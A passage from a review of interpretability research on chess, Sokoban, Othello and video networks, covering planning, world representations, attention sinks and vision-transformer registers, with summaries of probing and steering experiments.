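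where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the layer's probability for move $m$ and $\Delta c_m$ is how much that move changes the score. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 40, its value is 7 − 12 = −5. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent's king, and later layers shifted towards protecting their own.

Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network against this shift. Reducing Leela's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at the next-to-last layer worked best, recovering 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved.

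That alone doesn't show that caution had overridden a finished solution, because with steering Leela also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making Leela more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. Better evidence for an override is that 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last MLP. The training objective doesn't explain the failures, because the search that supplies Leela's training targets put 93% of its weight on the right move when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on these puzzles. A plausible explanation is that caution usually works in ordinary games, and positions like these are too rare for training to correct it. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 positions.

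### A Sokoban network that builds its plan in steps

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban network that researchers have studied most closely is recurrent and convolutional, with no attention. Its three layers run three times before each step in the game, and it keeps a memory for every square from one step to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a search program, from rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step.

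In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict, from the network's memory for each square, which way a box there would next be pushed. Together, these predictions form a plan for the level. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network uses this plan, the researchers edited the memory to change the probe's prediction. The box went the new way in 49% of attempts. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all the other directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box.

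Sometimes the agent walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this to gain computing time before committing to a plan. The plan does improve faster during these circles. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving, and waiting replaced many of the circling steps. Leela's network can't gain computing time this way because it processes every position with the same 15 layers.

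*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed how the network builds the plan. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Wiping the stored contents of the path channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

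Suppose a box has to travel six squares to the right to reach its target. The network first marks a square or two beside the box, and a square or two beside the target, in a channel for pushes to the right. Small grids of weights called plan-extension kernels then lengthen both marked stretches square by square until they meet. Other kernels handle corners by passing the activation to a channel for a different direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels spread back along the path, erasing dead-end routes from the far end. If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. When the researchers cut the suppressing connections in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

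This is one of the most complete accounts of a learned algorithm for a network of this size, and it has passed a demanding test. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the plan-extension kernels by 1.4. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

Whether the network searches depends on how search is defined. The 2024 study defined it as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best, and found no good evidence of it. The 2025 study found competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but no score for a complete plan. Short routes are usually chosen because their two ends meet first.

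### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system whose design Leela follows, raises the question of whether a network's knowledge of the game can be useful to people. AlphaZero combines a convolutional network with an external search. Earlier researchers had used probes to find many familiar chess concepts in the network's activations. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

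They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot z^{+} \geq v \cdot z^{-},$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the network's activations at matching points in the preferred and rejected lines. A direction like this picks out something the good line has and the poor one lacks. They kept a direction only if example positions could teach it to a weaker version of the network, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

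Four leading grandmasters then solved positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and solved new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. This is encouraging, but with only four players and no untaught comparison group, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with that style of puzzle.

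The experiment also doesn't show that AlphaZero's network looks ahead by itself, because the search generated the future positions and fed them to the network one at a time. The directions capture how the network evaluates a plan that the search has already generated.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the model, gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could end the line with "habit" and reword the rest to fit. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a different word made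 the line end in that word 70% of the time.

A language model could produce such a couplet without planning, by writing most of the line and then finding a rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a suitable context beforehand (backward planning). For example, a model that is going to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" needs to write "an" first. In Qwen3-14B, an open model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and ablating them made "an" less likely. Smaller Qwen3 models often wrote "a" instead.

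Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in language models writing couplets. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it needs to match.

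Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyming word in the second line and the words leading up to it. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete what was left. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did point towards the rhyme.

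The disagreement is partly about the test. A line can point towards its rhyme more than expected by chance without having been composed for it to the degree Hanna and Ameisen require. The location of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues often steered at the last word of the first line, the word to be rhymed with. Changing that word's vector may change the rhyme the model looks up later, whether or not it has planned anything.

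In *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a probe at the line break read the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later in the largest models of three families. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the line break with one from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines. The same patch had almost no effect in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, so those models had the rhyme available at the line break but didn't use it. Patching the rhyming word itself did work well in them. In Gemma, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme from the word to the line break, and patching only that route gave about 90% of the full effect.

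The most recent of these studies, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tried to reproduce the Claude result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a rhyme feature had an effect right next to the point where the rhyme word was due, but none at the line break. In a final test, Jacopin replaced all activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude finding extends, since all four models are far smaller than Claude.

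The evidence that models store and use a rhyme at the line break comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. Most of the other models tested seem to look back at the first line when they produce the rhyme. These experiments don't cover the largest current models, which may plan more.

### One kind of behaviour, several mechanisms

| Network | Where it holds information about the future | How that information affects the next output |
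|---|---|---|
| Leela | the square where a later move would land | attention carries it to the first move's square in one pass |
| Sokoban network | path channels along the whole route | kernels extend the route over many passes, and the channels give the next push |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | features for possible rhymes at the line break | they influence the wording of the line as well as its last word |
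| Gemma-3-27B | the line break, after five heads copy the rhyme there | later words draw on it to produce the rhyme |

All four networks use information about a later output before they produce it, so it is fair to say the behaviour recurs, but the mechanisms differ too much to count as one circuit. The Sokoban network has no attention heads and builds its plan from local steps that it repeats and stores in memory. Leela must finish within a single pass, and it can store each future move at the token for the relevant square because all 64 squares are tokens from the start. A language model has no token yet for the word it will write, so it must store any plan at an existing token.

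Leela's L12H12 and Gemma's five heads look like the closest match, since both carry information to where the network will use it. But Gemma's heads copy a sound from a word already in the text, while L12H12 carries information that earlier layers had to work out about a move nobody has played. The mechanism can vary even within one model, as Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 uses different circuits for "an accountant" and for couplets.

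The training tasks may explain why look-ahead is easier to find in game-playing networks than in language models. Leela learns to predict, in one pass, the move a search would choose, and the Sokoban agent loses a level after one bad push. During ordinary training, a language model always receives the correct previous words, even if it would have chosen worse ones, so it is penalized little for poor preparation. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from what they have already written.

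## Do networks represent the world with simple, reusable variables?

Leela receives the chessboard as input, so it doesn't have to work out where the pieces are. Many other networks must infer the state of the world they predict, and they could store it in different ways. A video game's physics engine, for example, stores each object's position and velocity as a few numbers. It uses the same numbers to move the object, draw it and detect collisions, so changing one number changes everything that depends on it.

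Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, seems to store its board in a similar way. Networks trained on video don't seem to store motion this way, but the evidence is less direct.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, such as A4, and the network received neither the board nor the rules. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that began with one of the four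 possible opening moves did almost as well.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a nonlinear probe, being so powerful, may have worked out the board when the network never did. Li and colleagues had tested this by adjusting the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then repeating the adjustment at each later layer. They counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out when predicting the legal moves on the edited board. The average fell from 2.68 errors without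 the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

The network's representation of the board was simpler than these probes suggested. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square as mine, yours or empty from the perspective of the player about to move. A linear probe predicted these labels with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white or empty.

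The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can add features but can't multiply them. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t.$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ as separate directions, no weighted sum of them gives $c$, but a nonlinear probe can learn their product. The 75% score also fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

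Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding vectors. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the running vector at every layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

These directions are specific to each square, so the network has many "mine" directions rather than one. They may still have a common structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the colour as separate concepts and reports structure that the directions share.

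### Simple variables, complicated rules

A network can use a simple code for the board but compute it in a complicated way. The first step is straightforward. Attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares the players have already used. A linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before these heads act and 98.9% of the time immediately afterwards.

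The discs' colours are harder to work out, because one disc can flip many times in a game. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to update the board after each move, as an ordinary program would. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

OthelloGPT seems to rely on many local rules rather than simple, reusable variables. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite an earlier example of a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. To find such neurons, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the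 variation in activation.

They then checked whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each square, they ablated the neurons matching one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell by 0.062 on average in positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.031 where a different pattern did. (These figures leave out the 4 × 4 centre of the board, where the difference was smaller.) The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of positions and 0.8% of the second. The neurons help with the patterns their trees describe, but in most positions the network can recognise the legal move without them.

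*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post about the same network, concludes that the network probably has no single compact procedure for working out the board. A reader suggests in a comment that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Local rules are consistent with the editing results, which show that later layers use the board state, however the network works it out.

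The network doesn't always need the whole board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network probably combines the board with shortcuts.

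Other transformers can learn the game too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

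Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's. They report close alignment, with up to 99% accuracy even when the method had no paired examples to learn from. This evidence for a shared board representation is weakened by the choice of layer, because final-layer vectors directly determine a model's prediction. Two models that predict the same legal moves could have similar vectors there without representing the board in the same way. Yuan and Søgaard didn't test this possibility by editing the representations.

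### Speed first, then direction

The most detailed study of video models is *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, by Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on every layer of three V-JEPA 2 models of different sizes, and on every layer of VideoMAE-v2, a transformer that learns by filling in missing pixels.

One set of probes classified scenes as possible or impossible, where an impossible scene might show an object vanishing or changing shape. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model had a similar jump, but the smaller ones had no reliable jump. Probes for detecting shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying photographs did not. The jump therefore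 seems related to following events over time.

Joseph and colleagues tested what becomes readable at that point using videos of a ball rolling across a plain floor in one of eight directions. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only at the jump. Earlier layers contain information about direction, but it is scattered and tied to particular places in the picture. At layer 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, single patches begin to carry enough information to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the picture begins to work on the other half.

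Many neurons at this depth respond most to one direction and less as the motion turns away from it. If $\theta$ is the direction of motion, a neuron's activation is roughly

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta.$$

A neuron with $\beta_{\cos} = 1$ and the other two coefficients at zero gives 1 for motion at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°. The neurons' preferred directions cover the whole circle. A circle needs only two dimensions, so changing two numbers should be enough to change the direction, but this had little effect when Joseph and colleagues tried it.

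They therefore counted how many dimensions carry the information. They trained a probe, removed from the activations everything it had read, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. Around the jump, they found 40 to 50 independent features for direction. Changing the features from a single probe barely moved the direction that a separate probe read from the network, but changing those from 20 probes together moved that reading from 82.9° to 11.9° away from the target.

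This shows that direction can be read from many places, but not that the network uses them all. A linear probe for direction reads only two dimensions, so editing just those two would completely control its output. The edit needs dozens of dimensions because probes trained on different videos pick up different copies of the information. The experiment can't show how many of these copies the later layers use, because it measures the result with a probe.

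### Comparing a video network with a physics engine

Joseph and colleagues compare their findings with five predictions for a network that works like a physics engine.

| A physics engine would | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| work out acceleration from velocity | acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| store horizontal and vertical velocity | speed and direction are a better description |
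| reuse motion variables for different tasks | direction and the possible-or-impossible judgement have nearly orthogonal subspaces |
| keep each variable in a few dimensions | direction takes up dozens |
| keep an object's motion in a particular place | direction is readable from many patches after the jump |

Some of the findings are weaker evidence against a physics engine than others. Each accelerating ball started from rest, so a probe could have calculated its acceleration from the distance the ball travelled. A physics engine could also store speed and direction instead of horizontal and vertical velocity, and attention could copy one variable to many patches.

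The most important prediction is reuse. A network with a general variable for direction should be able to use it when judging whether a ball's path is possible. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspace read by direction probes with the subspace read by probes that distinguish possible from impossible scenes. At layer 8, the direction subspace covered 136 of the network's 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain 13.3% (136/1,024) of any other subspace on average. The direction subspace contained 12.9% of the other probes' subspace, so the two overlap no more than chance would predict.

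However, one set of probes came from videos of a single ball on a plain floor and the other from videos of more complicated scenes. The network might represent direction somewhat differently in each. A stronger test would be to remove direction from the activations for the complicated scenes and check whether the network could still distinguish the impossible ones.

The two abilities do share some attention heads. When Joseph and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to nearby patches and moments in the layers around the jump, the share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%, and accuracy on impossible scenes fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy on photographs barely changed. The network could therefore reuse a process for comparing nearby patches over time without reusing a variable for direction.

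### Can one vector change the network's physics?

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single vector can steer a video network's judgement of what is possible. This seems to conflict with the claim that many dimensions have to change together, but the study covers a different variable and does not test steering the direction of motion.

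Alam trained a probe to recognise impossible scenes from activations at layer 5 of VideoMAE-base, a small 12-layer network. Adding the probe's direction to the activations strongly enough made the probe class every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe class every video as possible.

The result follows almost automatically from the method. The probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ the probe's weights. Adding $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to $h$ raises the score by

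$$\alpha\,\frac{w \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert} = \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert,$$

whatever the video shows. With a large enough $\alpha$, the verdict has to change. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect, and took this as evidence that the network represents physics in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, so nothing that happens later could change its verdict.

The study suggests that the possible-or-impossible judgement may need fewer dimensions than direction. Alam estimates two or three, compared with about 20 for direction in V-JEPA 2. But Alam's probe was right only 70% of the time, and did almost as well at the first layer as at the fifth. Because its accuracy was already so low, a few rounds of removing features would bring it close to chance. The study does not test the claim about direction, and gives only weak evidence that other physical variables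 are simpler.

### Why a readable variable may go unused

Suppose a network's running vector contains two numbers, and later layers use only the first. If the second equals the speed of a ball, a probe can read the speed perfectly, but changing that number doesn't affect the output. Information can remain in a network simply because it was in the input and no layer removed it.

A probe can also rely on a clue other than the variable it is meant to detect. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that a probe on SigLIP, a network for still images, identified the direction of motion 97.4% of the time, and a probe on V-JEPA, which learns from video, did so 98.8% of the time. The object's starting position revealed the direction, so neither result required information about motion. When the probe had to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards, it scored 65.3% on SigLIP and 80.8% on V-JEPA. Joseph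 and colleagues varied the starting positions of their rolling balls, which should prevent this shortcut.

Editing a variable and checking the network's own output, as the Othello studies did, is a better test than checking the edit with another probe.

### The same network in different worlds

Othello-GPT and V-JEPA 2 differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show why their representations differ. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) therefore trained the same transformer design on both Othello and Rayworld, a simple world where two discs drift in straight lines at constant speed. In Rayworld, the network receives a single row of brightness readings, one for each ray in a fan, and predicts the next row.

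They edited the networks' activations to flip an Othello disc or move a Rayworld disc. Then they compared the next prediction with what a simulator would produce after the same change:

$$\text{edit index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{new}}$ is the distance from the prediction to the correct output with the edit, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the distance to the correct output without it. Both distances cover only the parts of the output that should change. If the prediction is 1 unit from the new output and 9 from the old, the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. An edit that does nothing scores close to −1.

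| World | Probe skill (1 is perfect) | Linear-probe edit | Nonlinear-probe edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, normal rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, exact positions, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, position ranges, 5 rays | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

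Othello without flipping is an example of a readable variable that the network doesn't use. The normal placement rules still apply, but discs never change colour, so every game fills in the same checkerboard of colours in a different order. A probe can therefore read the colours perfectly from which squares are occupied, even in an untrained network. The trained network doesn't need to represent colour separately, so editing the colour has no useful effect.

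The inverse map in the last column works in the opposite direction from a probe. Brodjian and colleagues trained it to turn the simulator's state into a full activation vector, which then replaced the network's own vector at one layer. It could move a disc in Rayworld, but edits based on probes could not. They suggest that the network shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a picture of the next one without ever storing a list of disc positions, and that the inverse map succeeds by writing part of that picture.

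### What explains the difference?

Continuous motion is part of the explanation. When Brodjian and colleagues described each disc's position by ranges instead of exact coordinates, edits based on probes worked better, especially with few rays. But fewer rays also meant fewer ranges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a coarser picture from the effect of having fewer positions to choose from. Edits also failed in a version of Othello without flipping, even though that world is discrete. And simple controls can work in continuous physics, since Joseph and colleagues cite a transformer trained on physics simulations that other researchers could steer with only a few dimensions.

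The form of the output matters less. Brodjian and colleagues treated each row of readings as a token and trained a Rayworld network to predict the next token, as Othello-GPT does, but edits based on probes still failed.

The best-supported explanation is that a network learns an editable variable when its predictions require one. A network needs different internal states for two histories only if those histories can lead to different futures. In normal Othello, almost any difference between two boards can affect a later move. In Rayworld, however, the network can predict the next row well from the recent ones without working out the discs' positions.

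Brodjian and colleagues tested this by showing Rayworld from a different viewpoint in each frame. The network had to form its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so the same state had to work for all of them. With eight rays, the index for linear-probe edits to exact positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and for nonlinear-probe edits from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain was smaller with 128 rays. As the theory predicts, the gain disappeared when the final step had access to the whole history.

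A network can also learn a representation of the board that works for more than one game. *MetaOthello* (Brodjian et al., 2026) finds that linear probes can read whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty in networks trained on a mixture of Othello variants. Probes trained on one variant can even be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another.

Large video networks may gain little from learning compact variables of this kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that most video generators keep no compact state and use the earlier frames directly. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE are not generators of that kind, but they can also use the whole clip at every layer. A spread-out code for motion would therefore make sense, though nobody has yet trained them with changing viewpoints to see whether the code becomes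 simpler.

The probes could also be testing for the wrong variables. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A video network might likewise have a simple code for some property other than direction across the screen. In V-JEPA 2's training, a separate network called the predictor fills in the hidden parts of each clip. Researchers could test whether the network uses a ball's direction by editing that direction in its representation and checking whether the predictor then predicts the ball somewhere else, as the Othello experiments did with the board.

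## Do all transformers develop attention sinks?

If attention itself causes a pattern to form inside a network, that pattern should appear in all transformers, whatever their training data. The best candidate is the attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention whatever its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in most layers, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found something similar in BERT, an older language model with bidirectional attention. Its heads often give more than half of their attention to commas, full stops and the markers that open and separate passages.

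### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head gives every token $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ for its relevance to token $i$, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head has nothing useful to add at the current token, and three ordinary tokens each have a score of 0 and a value of 10. Each gets a weight of one third, and the head adds an unwanted 10 to the running total. Now include a fourth token, the sink, with a score of 5 and a value of 0. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%, so the head adds only 0.2.

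Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head on a task of this kind, outputting zero for some tokens and copying the others. The head consistently learned to use a sink with a value near zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a softmax transformer needs a sink for some tasks. If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when the attention weights don't have to add up to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by replacing softmax with a function that weights each token independently, and no sinks formed in models of up to a billion parameters.

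In a causal model, the first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with a start marker relies on the marker and performs much worse without it. A model trained without a marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first.

### Sinks and massive activations in language models

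The sink token in a language model usually also carries massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels (fixed positions) of the token's running vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that attention concentrates on the tokens with these values soon after the values appear. Massive activations are distinct from the sink itself, which is a pattern in where other tokens attend.

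In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the first token comes to produce enormous values in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a direction that makes an early MLP produce the enormous values, which stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. In all seven models they checked, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered these values when placed first.

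Normalisation, the rescaling before each attention layer and MLP, turns these values into a sink. For example, the token vectors (3000, 4, −2, 1) and (3000, −1, 5, 2) both become almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0) when rescaled to length 2. The difference between the tokens nearly disappears, so a head can learn to recognise this constant vector and attend to it by default.

To test whether sinks require massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one part of the setup at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are, and perplexity measures prediction error (lower is better).

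| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention layer and MLP | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Learned gates on the attention output | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

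Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and massive activations do different jobs, because sinks remained when the massive activations shrank, and massive activations grew tenfold when most of the sinks disappeared. In their account, massive activations work like extra fixed parameters available throughout the network, while sinks help particular heads attend to nearby words rather than distant text. The gates support this account of sinks, because a gate can scale down a head's output directly. Gates whose scaling didn't depend on the current context left most of the sinks in place.

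*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to massive activations rather than to softmax, and reports that completely removing sinks hurts performance. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models that kept their sinks after losing most of their massive activations. Removing sinks may hurt a model that has learned to rely on them, even though a model trained with gates works without them.

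### Registers in vision transformers

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues described a related problem in vision transformers. A few patches, usually in plain background, had much longer vectors than the rest and drew heavy attention from the class token. These vectors held little information about their own patch but a good deal about the whole picture. They proposed that large networks reuse uninformative patches as storage. When they trained networks with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, these served as the storage instead, and the attention maps became much cleaner.

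Retraining a network takes a lot of compute, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the cause of the long vectors. In a base-size OpenCLIP network, fewer than ten neurons in one MLP appear to produce them, and the heavy attention starts immediately afterwards. When Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of each such "register neuron" to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the long vector moved to that patch. They could even arrange the long vectors in the shape of a heart.

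They then moved the long vectors out of the image tokens and into one blank token added to the already trained network. In DINOv2, this raised a standard segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as in a version trained with registers. Classification accuracy stayed at 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for trained registers. Switching the neurons off in OpenCLIP instead cut its accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs these vectors somewhere.

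Not every vision transformer has the problem, though. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found high-norm tokens (those with unusually long vectors) in both small and large networks, but not in DINO or the small and base sizes of DINOv2. They also trained classifiers to name the object in a picture from a single token, either an ordinary one or one from the 2% with the longest vectors.

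| Network | Ordinary token | Top 2% by length |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The storage explanation fits the first three networks. The small DINOv2 has no real outliers, so its two figures are close. Swin and PVT, transformers that process a picture at several resolutions, divide information between tokens differently. In PVT, the longest vectors were worse for identifying the object but predicted their own position perfectly.

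Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that the large DINOv2 has patches that receive heavy attention without having long vectors at the output. But they measured length only at the last layer, so they would have missed a vector that grew long and then shrank inside the network, as massive activations do in language models. Jiang and colleagues did find register neurons in this network.

### The same pattern can do two jobs

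A sink with a value near zero lets a head do nothing. A sink with an ordinary value adds much the same vector to every token that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They found both kinds in DINOv2. Setting the values of the "do nothing" sinks to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, while giving these sinks ordinary values was much more disruptive. Setting the values of broadcasting sinks to zero had a large effect, but replacing them with values from a different picture had a much smaller one. These sinks therefore seem to broadcast mostly the same thing for every picture, which is surprising if they mainly serve to share a summary of the scene.

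Registers become both "do nothing" sinks and broadcasting sinks, so they move the computation rather than remove it. Gates got rid of most sinks in Sun and colleagues' language models. In a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found that gates reduced the number of "do nothing" sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80, so the remedy transfers to vision only in part.

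### Language models that take in pictures

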